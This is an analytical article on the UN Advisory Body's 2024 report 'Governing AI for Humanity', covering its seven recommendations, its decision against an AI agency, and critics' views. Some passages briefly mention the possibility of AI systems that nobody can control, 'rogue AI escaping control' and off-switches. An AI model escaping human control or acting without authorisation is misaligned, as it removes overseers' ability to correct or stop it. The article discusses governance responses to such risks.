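# Assessments of the UN Advisory Body's 2024 Report "Governing AI for Humanity"

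## What the report proposed

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, is a report on how countries might govern artificial intelligence together. The United Nations released it on 19 September 2024, three days before member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital matters. It makes seven recommendations, chiefly for an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue among governments. The UN General Assembly set up both in a resolution of August 2025, which *New places for AI Governance at the UN* (2025) describes. Critics disagreed on whether the recommendations together gave the UN too much to do or too little.

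### The authors and their mandate

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023 for a term of twelve months, with Carme Artigas and James Manyika as co-chairs. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. They served in a personal capacity, so the report does not bind their employers. Members included the director of an AI centre at a Moscow university and the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, the first two people listed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023).

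The terms of reference called for two reports, the second of which could include detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency". But the members also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect current UN structures and "national, regional, and industry prerogatives".

The interim report, published in December 2023, set out five principles, and seven functions that international governance should perform, from scanning the horizon for risks up to "binding accountability norms" (United Nations, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles*, 2023). The Advisory Body then held 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with more than 500 experts, read over 250 written submissions, and polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries about risks. Another poll asked about 120 experts about opportunities.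 Drafting the final report took less than three months.

The final report is a majority consensus. In a note at the front, the members state that none of them has to endorse every point and affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably they meant "unanimous"). The report does not list dissents, so readers cannot tell which recommendations divided the group.

### Three gaps

Hundreds of AI guidelines and principles already existed by 2024, but the Advisory Body found that too few countries were involved in these initiatives, that the initiatives were poorly coordinated, and that too little was done to put them into practice. It based its argument for new institutions on these three gaps.

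The evidence for the first gap became the best-known figure in the final report. The Advisory Body took seven initiatives that governments had launched outside the UN between 2019 and 2024:

- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI
- a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI
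- a 2023 statement by the ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies
- the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain
- the ministerial statement from the follow-up summit in Seoul in 2024

The report then counted how many of the seven initiatives each of the UN's 193 member states had joined. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all of them. Another 118 countries had joined none, and the remaining 68 had joined some, 44 of them only one or two. The 118 include 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of 23 in Eastern Europe. Every state in the group of Western European countries and their allies had joined at least one.

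These results depend partly on which seven initiatives the Advisory Body chose. It described them as recent, prominent and interregional, but did not say how it judged prominence, and it conceded in a footnote that they "are not always directly comparable". Because one of them is a statement by the G7's own ministers, at most seven countries could have been party to all seven, however open the other six were. The Advisory Body also did not count a country as party to an initiative merely because the European Union or the African Union, to which it belonged, had signed up.

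The seven initiatives include no regional ones, although ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance* mistakenly counted the EU's AI law among them. They also exclude the UN's own texts, namely the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, on trustworthy AI and on building AI capacity. The Assembly had adopted the first of those resolutions unanimously, so all 118 countries belonged to a body that had already agreed on a text about AI. The final report states that it excludes UN texts. The press release, the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), drops the words "non-United Nations" and describes the 118 as "missing entirely", and ABC News later described them as missing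 "from any conversation".

With those corrections, the count still supports a narrower but fairly strong claim that most of Africa, Asia and Latin America had no part in the forums where richer states worked out their approach to AI. Attendance was also uneven among the leading AI countries. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley text but not the Seoul one six months later. The Advisory Body thought these gaps mattered for both fairness and results, because a ban on a dangerous kind of AI works only if countries everywhere accept it.

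The coordination gap exists both outside and inside the UN. Outside it, nothing obliged standards bodies, research efforts and training schemes to work together. Inside it, the Advisory Body counted 27 instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and another 29 non-binding documents specifically about AI. Each belongs to an agency with its own field, such as health or telecommunications, and no agency covers every field.

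The third gap was implementation. Governments and companies made commitments that nobody followed up, and many countries lacked the means to act on theirs. None of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters was in a developing country. The Advisory Body noted that this is a rough proxy, since most of those clusters lack the specialised chips that advanced AI needs.

### The panel and the dialogue

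The Advisory Body proposed the panel because much fundamental AI research had moved into private companies and governments had trouble telling "hype from reality". It wanted 30 to 50 experts from many disciplines, serving as volunteers and in a personal capacity. Governments would nominate some members and others would nominate themselves, as with the Advisory Body itself. The panel would run for three to five years at first, and the Secretary-General would review whether to extend it.

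The panel would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, identifying where scientists agree and where they need to do more research. It would also publish quarterly digests on areas where AI could help with the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 targets for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and education, and ad hoc reports to warn of new risks or gaps in governance as they appeared. The panel would collect and explain existing research, including the scientific report on advanced AI commissioned by the British government, but would not necessarily do its own. This is a lot of work for volunteers who would meet in person perhaps twice a year, and the plan relies on UN staff to carry it out.

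The dialogue was to be the political counterpart to the panel. Governments would meet twice a year, alongside existing diplomatic meetings in New York or Geneva, to compare their approaches to AI. Companies and civil society groups would contribute in a separate part of the session. One meeting a year might concentrate on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments would also discuss the panel's reports and could voluntarily share AI incidents that had "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". The Advisory Body left open whether every state would attend every session or a rotating, regionally balanced group would sometimes meet instead.

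Neither body would make rules. The Advisory Body called global governance of every aspect of AI "impossible and undesirable", given how far states' interests diverge. It hoped that regular contact between governments that disagree would build habits and shared terms on which they could later base firmer agreements. In one footnote, it went further and suggested that participants in the dialogue might debate a ban on developing uncontrollable AI systems.

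### The other five recommendations

An AI standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and technical standards and identify where new ones are needed. The main standards bodies had published 117 AI standards by June 2024, up from three in 2018, but had not agreed on what words like "fairness" or "safety" mean. The Advisory Body did not want the UN to write more standards.

Three recommendations concern resources. A capacity development network would link UN-affiliated training centres, ideally with one or two in each region, and give researchers in poorer countries access to the centres' expertise, data and compute (the computing power needed to train and run AI models). A global fund, financed by public and private contributions, would pay for shared compute, data sets and testing tools. The Advisory Body estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1 per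 cent of private AI investment in 2023. It acknowledged that the fund could only "put a floor under the AI divide" and could not bring countries to the frontier of AI development. A global data framework would supply common principles and model contracts for AI training data. It would not create new data rights, and its results would not have to be legally binding.

The last proposal is a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, which the Advisory Body called the "glue". It would report to the Secretary-General, support the other six proposals, and coordinate the UN's many agencies.

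### Why there was no AI agency

Guterres had said in 2023 that he would look favourably on an AI agency, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Advisory Body considered one but decided against it, because its consultations had made clear that "the case for an agency with reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers" had not been made so far, and member states had shown little appetite for an expensive new organisation.

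The second reason is political. The first is weaker than it looks, because the Advisory Body presented it as something it had heard and did not argue for it. Elsewhere, the final report cites feedback on the interim report that states would need treaty obligations before it made sense to build an institution to verify them. Some international and civil society organisations, however, had asked for a body with "muscle and teeth". Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), from a group that had supported the members' work throughout, noted a change of method. The interim report had started from functions and meant to let the form of institutions follow, while the final report looked for mechanisms to fill gaps in the existing patchwork.

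The report closes with a long discussion of which lessons from older institutions might apply to AI. One of these institutions is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published climate research for governments. The Advisory Body concluded from its example that a shared scientific understanding has to come before a shared policy. This is the main argument for the proposed panel, although the members also warned against copying the IPCC or any other precedent directly.

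Under the International Atomic Energy Agency, states accept inspections and in return get help with peaceful nuclear technology. The Advisory Body liked this exchange as a model for AI but doubted that the enforcement would transfer. Nuclear programmes depend on specific materials, largely under state control, and the weapons are costly to build and hard to hide. The Advisory Body expected weaponised AI to be cheaper to build and easier to hide. The report also considered the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose safety standards work because countries can refuse market access to those who ignore them, and because industry experts help to write them. But civil and military uses of general-purpose AI are harder to tell apart than civil and military aircraft. Another model was the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering without a treaty, through peer review and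 damage to the reputation of those who fail to comply.

So the refusal was provisional. At the launch Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and a member of the Advisory Body, told reporters that "it's not saying that we would never need something like that", as ABC News reported. The final report names developments that could justify a formal move towards an agency:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain
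- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the systems of 2024

An agency might then set safety norms, investigate incidents, verify that states keep their obligations and coordinate emergency responses.

The final report describes these thresholds but attaches no measurements to them. It assigns nobody to declare that AI has crossed one, and member states would decide whether to start a formal process. The Advisory Body itself warned that AI moves so fast that governments that wait until a danger is plain may be too late to respond. To address this, it proposed a "watching brief", under which the panel would commission research on the question and the dialogue would pool information about incidents. The decision against an agency therefore depends in large part on how well those two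 lighter bodies can detect dangers early.

### Military AI

The final report's discussion of weapons is short but specific. In a box in the chapter on risks, the Advisory Body stated that "kill decisions should not be automated through AI" and called for clear red lines around unlawful uses, including letting AI select and engage targets on its own. It counted 120 member states in favour of a new treaty on autonomous weapons and urged governments to finish negotiating one by 2026, as Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for. It also wanted states to require arms manufacturers to carry out legal and technical reviews, and to keep powerful systems away from terrorist and criminal groups.

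None of this appeared in the seven recommendations. The executive summary says the AI office's focus "should be on civilian applications", a sentence missing from the matching passage in the main text. The dialogue was slightly more open to military questions, since a footnote lists the UN's disarmament office among its possible contributors. Yet peace and security had three deep-dive sessions during the consultations, more than any other topic. Of the experts polled, 75 per cent were concerned or very concerned about states using AI in armed conflict, the second-highest figure among 14 areas of harm. Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, an international lawyer and one of the 39 members, named weaponised AI and autonomous weapons as the biggest threats in an interview for Silicon Republic's *UN AI body*. The Advisory Body thus took a firm position on autonomous weapons but left action to governments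 in other negotiations.

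## The case for a smaller UN role and for research before rules

Some critics thought that even this light set of proposals gave the UN too much to do. Cameron Kerry, a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, made the most developed case for a smaller role in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (Kerry, 2024). It was published on 29 August 2024, three weeks before the final report, so Kerry was reviewing a draft that had leaked in July. Kerry welcomed the draft's plans to widen access to AI but objected to most of the rest, which would place the UN Secretariat as a "superstructure" over work that other organisations were already doing.

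Since Kerry worked from a draft, the criticism applies to the final report only where the text survived. Most of it did.

| Subject | July draft, as Kerry quoted or described it | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Need for global governance | "irrefutable" | "irrefutable" |
| Existing initiatives | Cannot be "truly global in reach and comprehensive in coverage" | Same words in the summary; the main text exempts "a couple of initiatives emerging from the United Nations" |
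| Policy dialogue | Would "set the framework for global cooperation" | Can "set the framework for international cooperation" |
| Standards exchange | Would evaluate standards and identify where more are needed | Same tasks, with a statement that the UN should not add standards of its own |
| Global fund | Would also pay for tools to test "governance, safety, and interoperability solutions" | Still covers testing tools and governance and safety solutions |

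Kerry could accept an AI office in the Secretariat if it acted as a facilitator and did not make policy. The office described in the final report formally meets that condition. But the Advisory Body also suggested that the office spend part of its first year on the kind of work Kerry wanted the UN to avoid, including a "global governance risk taxonomy" and a policy dialogue that would begin with risk thresholds and safety frameworks.

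### Small groups and overlapping networks

Kerry began by pointing out that much AI governance already existed. At least 70 countries had AI strategies by 2024, and the Council of Europe had identified some 450 governance initiatives. The draft described a "governance deficit", but Kerry could not find any function in it for managing risks or aligning national policies that others were not already performing.

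Kerry's best example is the Hiroshima process, which produced an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It combined a Japanese project in the G7, talks between the United States and the EU, and voluntary commitments that the White House had secured from leading companies. The G7 endorsed the code, and a "Friends Group" of 53 countries did the same in May 2024. A few governments were able to write the code and others to adopt it without waiting for all 193 UN member states to agree.

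Later events support Kerry's point about speed. Member states agreed on the idea of a UN panel in September 2024 but did not create it until August 2025, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes those negotiations as arduous. The panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. By contrast, a panel of international experts appointed by Britain produced a first scientific report on advanced AI within ten months of the Bletchley summit.

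Kerry's account of why the G7 took the lead is less convincing. Kerry wrote that its members are "the countries where AI has advanced the most". But China, which is not a member, came second in the 2023 ranking of national AI capacity that the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI used in its analysis. Only four of the top ten were G7 countries. Small groups act quickly partly because they leave out governments that would object, and those governments then have no obligation to follow the group's decisions.

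The Advisory Body called the existing arrangements a "patchwork". Kerry preferred "polycentric governance", a term associated with the economist Elinor Ostrom, for a system in which many decision-making centres share a problem and none is in charge of the others. Such a system lets governments form different coalitions for different issues, gives tasks to whoever has the skill and energy for them, and keeps working if one part fails. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) had predicted a similar outcome in March, a "regime complex" of several institutions rather than a single one.

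The Advisory Body did not really disagree. It also used the phrase "regime complex", and hoped that the AI office would become one node in it. The dispute is over whether such a network needs someone to connect its parts. The Advisory Body thought that regional and interregional initiatives might be incompatible if nobody did. Kerry could point to OECD definitions that were adopted in both EU law and General Assembly resolutions without such an office.

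Global Partners Digital, which wanted the UN to do more on human rights, also worried about centralisation. Advocacy groups can now approach many UN agencies and forums, and if one excludes them they can try another. A single office, probably in New York, might leave them with fewer places to raise their concerns.

Kerry's most basic objection was that the draft took for granted the need for global governance, which is not the same as global cooperation. AI clearly calls for cooperation, as Kerry had argued in earlier work. The final report does give reasons for global governance: AI's raw materials come from all over the world, companies deploy the same systems across borders, and harm in one country can start with a decision in another. These are reasons for countries to work together, but they do not show that a worldwide institution has to organise the work. The better argument, found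 elsewhere in the final report, is that if only some countries set safety rules, developers can move to those that do not, and governments will be tempted to compete by lowering standards. Neither voluntary networks nor a dialogue that cannot make rules offers an obvious solution to that problem.

### The dispute over the 118 countries

Kerry thought that the Advisory Body's count of countries outside the main AI initiatives overlooked two kinds of participation. Some countries take part indirectly, because the G7 includes the European Union and invites African Union leaders to its summits. Others are members of the existing groups, and Kerry listed 19 from the Global South, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

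Kerry's list weakens the count of 118 countries less than it seems to. Kerry drew it from the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Bletchley signatories and the Hiroshima Friends Group, and the Advisory Body's sample included all but the Friends Group. Most of the 19 countries on the list were therefore not among the 118. Even if all of them had been, 99 would remain.

Whether to count indirect participation is a matter of judgement. The Advisory Body chose not to count a state that was present only through the African Union, understandably, since an invited guest at a G7 summit does not draft the communiqué. It accepted that selective groups made sense while governments were still experimenting, and it noted that several of the initiatives let other countries sign up later. But it doubted that enough countries would join quickly enough, and signing a finished text is different from helping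 to write it.

The Advisory Body's main reply was that no initiative outside the UN can be truly global. Kerry argued that the gap was smaller than the draft implied, because every UN member state took part in adopting UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics. But UNESCO is a UN agency, so the example also supports the Advisory Body's view that only the UN can include every country.

### What the UN would do instead

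Kerry wanted the General Assembly to "focus relentlessly" on access to AI and the skills to use it. The UN's huge membership is an advantage for this work, and Kerry believed many member states cared more about productivity and not being left behind than about safety. Both of the Assembly's 2024 resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and one by China, put development first.

That is probably right about the general mood, but it simplifies what poorer countries want. The Advisory Body listed some subjects that matter to particular regions but seldom appear on the agendas of the major initiatives. They include access to computing power and training in AI, as Kerry would expect, but also discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict.

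A later sceptic saw more value in the UN as a meeting place. Ryan Nabil, who works on technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington, wrote *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role* (2025) in a personal capacity, in response to a UN consultation on the panel and the dialogue. He agreed with Kerry that the UN should not duplicate the OECD's work, and added that it cannot enforce binding rules on AI. Kerry treated the members' "very disparate interests" as a handicap, but Nabil thought they made the UN useful. He argued that most other forums bring together countries that already agree, so the rest need a place to argue, even if any formal deals are made elsewhere. He also wanted the panel to publish scientific disagreements instead of a majority view, and to set out policy options without prescribing any.

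Phil Siegel, co-founder of a group that runs emergency simulations, argued in Fox News (2024) that the final report settled for the lowest common denominator. In his view, it should have examined how outcomes would differ under, say, American and European regulation.

### Research before rules

Kerry doubted that AI was ready for central governance. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, thought it was not ready for much regulation of any kind, but drew the opposite conclusion about institutions. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, called for a new international body to study AI's risks. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, released Frazier's paper on 3 September 2024, sixteen days before the final report. It is therefore not a review of the Advisory Body's work, but a separate argument for something close to the proposed panel. (Meta helped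 to fund the series in which it appeared, with no editorial role according to the paper.)

Frazier described a cycle in which researchers investigate a technology's risks and make recommendations, and lawmakers act on them and fund research into what remains unknown. American car safety works this way. Insurers and governments collect accident reports, engineers design crash tests around the weaknesses those reports reveal, and regulators update their standards, so the next generation of cars faces harder tests. But this cycle began only after decades of deaths on the road. Frazier argued that regulation of a new technology always comes eventually but research into its risks may not, so the research needs deliberate support.

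Such research needs money, expertise and independence, and Frazier doubted that one country could supply enough of all three. Most of the money has to be public, because companies earn little from discovering hazards in their own products. The American government was putting $140 million into six AI research projects, while Meta planned to spend billions on computing. A proposed national research facility would have cost $2.6 billion to set up, but its planners also wanted it to preserve "American dominance" in AI, a goal unlikely to attract foreign scientists. An international body could pool funds, recruit from many countries and stay independent of any one government's industrial policy.

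### A shared laboratory or a panel of reviewers

Frazier compared two models for this body, CERN and the IPCC. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, brings scientists and machines together to do original research, while the IPCC only reviews what others have published.

CERN is the more attractive model for producing new knowledge, but Frazier thought governments were unlikely to copy it. Twelve neighbouring states with similar values founded it in the cooperative mood after the Second World War. They barred military work, agreed to pay according to national income, and in several cases closed their own laboratories in favour of the shared one. Few governments would do that with AI, which they regard as a source of wealth and military power. The United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips, and security rules complicated even its cooperation with Japan.

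The Advisory Body also saw limits to the comparison with CERN, because AI research is more dispersed than experimental physics. It suggested a "distributed-CERN" that would link computing centres in different regions, mainly to widen access. This would require less of governments than a central laboratory, but they would still have to share scarce computing power.

An IPCC for AI would be cheaper and would suit a field whose experts are scattered across the world. Frazier admired the IPCC's openness to challenge. For one part of its fifth assessment, 659 experts reviewed the first draft, and 800 experts and 26 governments commented on the second. Governments that might prefer milder findings can dispute them, and Frazier thought findings that survive this carry more weight.

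Frazier was much less impressed by how the IPCC is funded. About 25 countries contribute voluntarily, and in 2017 the United States withdrew $2 million, nearly half of the IPCC's annual operating expenses. The IPCC's authors are volunteers who find the work exhausting even with six or seven years between assessments. AI changes too fast for that timetable, and AI experts can earn more doing other work. These warnings apply to the Advisory Body's plan for a volunteer panel with yearly and quarterly deadlines.

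The proposed panel also differed from the IPCC in that governments would have no role in its conclusions. Frazier might have questioned this, believing that governments are more likely to act on findings they helped to produce, but acknowledged a long debate over whether their involvement harms the science. In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a design for the panel that drew on nuclear and aviation bodies as well as the IPCC.

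The paper ends with three lessons for the founders of the new body. They should write independence into its rules, for example by banning commercial research. They should secure continuing funds from a broad set of supporters. They should also recruit worldwide from the start, treating national research centres as "back-up plans". Fewer than 20 of the roughly 100 people who wrote the IPCC's first assessment represented the Global South, and Frazier doubted that governments would accept an AI report with a similar imbalance today.

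### Can a panel assess what companies do not publish?

Kerry thought the IPCC was a poor model for AI because climate scientists can draw on a vast stock of observations from across the world, whereas only a small group of experts knows most of the relevant data about AI. Frazier made a similar point, that private companies hold most of the data and computing power, but saw it as a reason to create an international body that could afford its own.

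Only the CERN model would give researchers the equipment to run their own large experiments, and Frazier had set that model aside as unrealistic. A panel that reviews published work depends on what companies choose to publish. Frazier mentioned that OpenAI withheld information about GPT-4 at its release and had complete discretion over what to share. The Advisory Body hoped that its panel would reduce this imbalance of information, but Kerry's argument is stronger on this point because the recommendation gives the panel no power to demand anything from companies.

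It is a limited victory, though. The British-appointed panel that Kerry cited as a success for small groups also studied a field in which companies keep much of their information private, and it still produced a useful report. Missing data makes an assessment less complete, but governments can at least learn from it which questions nobody outside the companies can answer.

The problem also complicates Frazier's case for putting research before rules. In the car safety example, crash tests depend on accident reports, and regulators decide which crashes manufacturers must report. If AI companies will not volunteer the equivalent information, governments may need at least one rule, a duty to disclose it, before research can get very far.

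## The case that the report avoided the hard questions

Unlike Kerry, who thought the UN was taking on too much, other critics thought the Advisory Body had asked too little of rich countries and the companies that own the technology. Scott Timcke, a researcher at the Cape Town think tank Research ICT Africa, published the broadest version of this criticism a week after the final report.

Timcke (2024) began *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"* with a problem from political philosophy. Thomas Nagel argued that a legitimate political order must treat everyone impartially and also respect each person's reasonable concern for their own interests. These requirements conflict when some people have far more than others. G. A. Cohen restated the problem in terms of sacrifice. Some sacrifices are so small that the rich cannot reasonably refuse them, and others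 are so large that the poor cannot reasonably demand them. Between these extremes, the poor can reasonably ask for sacrifices that the rich can reasonably refuse. The two sides may still find terms that both can justify if this range is narrow, but probably not if it is wide.

Timcke saw the same difficulty in AI governance. Most people accept that all countries should help shape AI, but each country has its own plans for it. Some fear strict rules will hold them back, while others fear lax rules will endanger everyone. In Timcke's reading, the Advisory Body tried to avoid this conflict by making the existing rules more coherent. That would help poorer countries a little, because powerful states and companies are best at exploiting inconsistent rules. But Timcke doubted that appeals to shared commitments could settle who owns and controls the technology.

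### Data centres and concentrated power

Timcke's first charge was that the final report draws attention away from the physical basis of AI: where the data centres are, which laws govern them and who controls them. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI did cover location, noting that two countries had half of the world's largest data centres and that only one African country had any of the top 300 computing clusters. Most developers rent computing power from large cloud companies, and renting can be expensive. One company in the Global South paid $70 million for three months of training a language model, many times what owning the chips would have cost.

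Timcke's charge is right on its main point, however, because the recommendations deal with access to computing power rather than control over it. Researchers in poorer countries would get time on shared machines, but none of the seven proposals concerns who owns the world's data centres or whose law applies to them. A government that now relies on foreign cloud companies would still rely on them if the proposals were carried out.

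Timcke also thought that the final report gave less prominence to concentrated power than the first draft had. This criticism is harder to accept, because the Advisory Body wrote in the executive summary that the concentration of decision-making in the AI sector "cannot be justified". Of the experts it polled, 74 per cent were concerned or very concerned about inequalities such as the concentration of wealth and power in a few hands. The report gives the problem enough prominence but proposes little to address it.

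Seven months earlier, David Kaye, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, had found it puzzling that the interim report did not mention competition law, given how concerned it was with concentrated power (*Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, 2024). The final report mentions competition law as a possible workshop subject. Elsewhere the Advisory Body correctly noted that competition policy belongs to national and regional authorities, but a UN forum could still help them compare cases. The Advisory Body hoped to reduce concentration indirectly, by giving smaller developers access to data and computing power.

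Kaye had also asked why "interoperability", meaning rules that are compatible across borders, should be the answer if concentration was the problem. Compatible rules suit multinational companies, but a country might protect its people better with different ones. The Advisory Body replied that incompatible regimes invite a race to the bottom, and that small businesses in developing countries had complained about the cost of inconsistent standards. The second reason does point to a group besides large companies that would benefit.

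Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, also worried in an article for The Conversation that Advisory Body members from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony might bring commercial bias as well as expertise. The members did not publish their disagreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether those from industry softened anything in the report.

### Money for the Global South

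Timcke found no concerted effort to direct investment towards the Global South, and thought redistribution remained a distant prospect. Taken literally, the first claim is wrong, because the proposed global fund would direct investment there. The Advisory Body also wrote that advanced economies have "both the capability and duty" to help other countries build AI capacity. It cited an analysis which found that developing countries other than China received only 3 per cent of private funding for companies working on the Sustainable Development Goals.

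The fund was a weak answer, though. Nobody would have to contribute, and the recommendation itself set no funding target. The estimate of at least $350 million a year appears in a separate box and includes contributions in kind, such as computing time.

The same box shows how hard it might be to raise that much. The Joint SDG Fund, a UN fund covering all 17 goals, had about 16 donors in 2023, who gave a total of $57.7 million, about a sixth of the lowest estimate for AI alone. Companies had given the fund $83,155 since 2017, and nothing in 2023 or in 2024 up to the time of writing. The fund's stream for digital projects had financed one project, worth $250,000. A World Bank partnership had invested much more, $10.7 billion in over 80 countries by the end of 2022, but it concentrated on broadband, data and public digital services.

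In Cohen's terms, the Advisory Body asked for a sacrifice so small, compared with what companies invest in AI, that the rich could hardly refuse it, yet made it voluntary. It did not address the harder question of how much more poor countries could reasonably demand. Timcke's broader complaint therefore holds despite the mistake about investment.

### Which uses to rule out

Timcke called the decision to set weapons aside "a significant error". The Advisory Body opposed automated kill decisions and supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it left both positions out of its recommendations. The omission looks odd because the body had named international security in its interim report as a field in which the UN has "unique legitimacy" to develop norms.

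Timcke also wanted the members to be more forthright about which kinds of AI development are ill-advised. The final report contains more of this than the criticism suggests. It includes statements that nobody should use children as subjects in AI experiments and that companies should not build addictive personalised features into their products. But these statements appear in boxes summarising discussions with outside experts, and the report makes no recommendations based on them.

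The interim report had envisaged a more systematic approach, in which an international body could start rating existing and upcoming AI models within six to twelve months, on a scale from "untenable" to low or no risk. The seven final recommendations include no such scale. The Advisory Body instead cited restrictions on human cloning and the 1975 limits on gene-splicing research as examples of the red lines that AI research may one day need.

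Assaad thought vague language was part of the problem. The Advisory Body had written that nobody understands all of AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or "predict its evolution". Assaad objected that this is true of some systems but not of AI in general, and that talk of AI evolving by itself shifts responsibility away from its developers. The first objection is fair, and later in the final report the Advisory Body wrote, more narrowly, that "many AI models remain opaque". In the second, Assaad overlooked the next sentence, where the Advisory Body complained that decision makers are not held accountable for systems they do not understand. Assaad also criticised "hallucinations", a word for false statements by chatbots, as a marketing term. The Advisory Body had used it only in brackets, after its preferred term, "confabulations".

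Assaad's more important point was that a global approach will work only if it accounts for how AI is used in particular fields. The Advisory Body did discuss some fields in detail. For example, it reported that half of the leading health data sets came from about a dozen organisations, nearly all in North America. But its recommendations are general, and it expected specialised UN agencies to deal with health, education and labour. That division of work is sensible, but a hospital or school would find little in the final report about which uses of AI are acceptable.

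### From functions to gaps

Global Partners Digital was disappointed that the final report dropped the interim report's rule that "form follows function" and set out to fill gaps instead. The group compared the result to a "plug-in". It feared that small additions to a crowded field would have little effect and would not strengthen existing initiatives.

Several of the interim report's proposals became weaker along the way.

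| Subject | Interim report, December 2023 | Final report, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Expert findings about every six months, with arrangements for access to companies' information | A panel issuing an annual report, quarterly digests and ad hoc reports, with no such arrangements in its mandate |
| Shared norms | A Global AI Governance Framework endorsed at the UN, which might need an international agreement | A dialogue in which governments compare their approaches |
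| Coordination | A new structure with "coordination and supervisory functions" | A small office that supports, advises and coordinates |
| Incidents and emergencies | A global capacity to monitor, report and respond rapidly | Voluntary sharing of information about incidents |
| Compliance | Possible binding norms, with enforcement more than 36 months away | Left to a possible future agency |

The Advisory Body thought it had kept to its method. It reported that feedback had "largely confirmed" the need for the functions in the interim report, and repeated that the functions mattered more than finding the right institution to copy. But its overview matches the seven recommendations to the three gaps, not to the functions, so readers have to work out for themselves which functions nobody would perform.

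Global Partners Digital thought the most serious loss was the work of agreeing on shared norms, which it considered central to the UN's purpose. The final report put more emphasis on cooperation. The group also wanted institutions to monitor risks and harmonise standards before anyone began widening access to AI. Timcke might well have disagreed with that order, since countries with little access would wait longer for it.

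### Human rights and a seat at the table

Kaye had hoped that the final report would turn its references to human rights into something practical. The interim report did not mention the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, which Kaye wanted to have a central role. Kaye suggested that the members choose specific harms, such as the use of AI to spread disinformation during elections, and identify the international law that applies and the bodies that could act on it.

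The Advisory Body responded in part, declaring that human rights "must be at the centre of AI governance" and writing them into the purposes of the dialogue and the capacity development network. The final report names the High Commissioner's office as a possible source of staff for the AI office and as a participant in work on standards, but not as one of the three UN agencies that would help lead the steering committee for the UN's work on AI. On elections, the report describes deepfake detection tools, rapid removal of deceptive content, and binding commitments to supplement companies' voluntary ones. It does not connect these measures to particular rules of international law, although Kaye had asked for this.

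Kaye also wanted civil society groups to be accredited members of the new forums, able to chair them as well as attend. The Advisory Body gave them places on the standards exchange and the fund's board, but in the policy dialogue they would have to share their part of each session with technology companies.

Global Partners Digital was uneasy about a single AI office for the same reason. It expected the office to grow out of the UN technology envoy's office and feared that it would be more closed and opaque. The group contrasted this with the Tunis Agenda, a 2005 UN agreement that gave companies and civil society a part in internet governance alongside states. The Advisory Body included outreach to civil society in the AI office's mandate, but outreach does not give a group the right to take part.

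### Enforcement and extreme risks

Some respondents to the interim report wanted a body with real powers, and Kaye had called for "a framework of law and enforcement". The Advisory Body had been fairly sympathetic in the interim report. It wrote that self-regulation was not enough and that member states would have to enforce binding norms. It also wrote that "rogue AI escaping control" could not be ruled out, and listed "off-switches" among the emergency measures that countries might develop together.

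The final report concentrates on near-term risks. Fewer than half of the experts polled were concerned or very concerned about AI systems taking unintended actions on their own. But the poll covered only the following 18 months, so it is weak evidence about dangers that take longer to develop. Not every critic wanted more attention to such dangers. Kaye praised the interim report for turning a debate about "civilization-ending tools" towards present harms such as discrimination and surveillance.

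On enforcement, the Advisory Body replied that states had little interest in an agency. It designed the AI office around "what could realistically be achieved within a year". This is a reasonable defence for not proposing inspectors, since governments would probably have ignored the idea. It does not explain why the final report also dropped lighter measures that would not have required an expensive new organisation. The interim report had suggested that states report on their conduct, as they do in the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights, and that companies agree to give researchers access to information.

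## What became of the proposals

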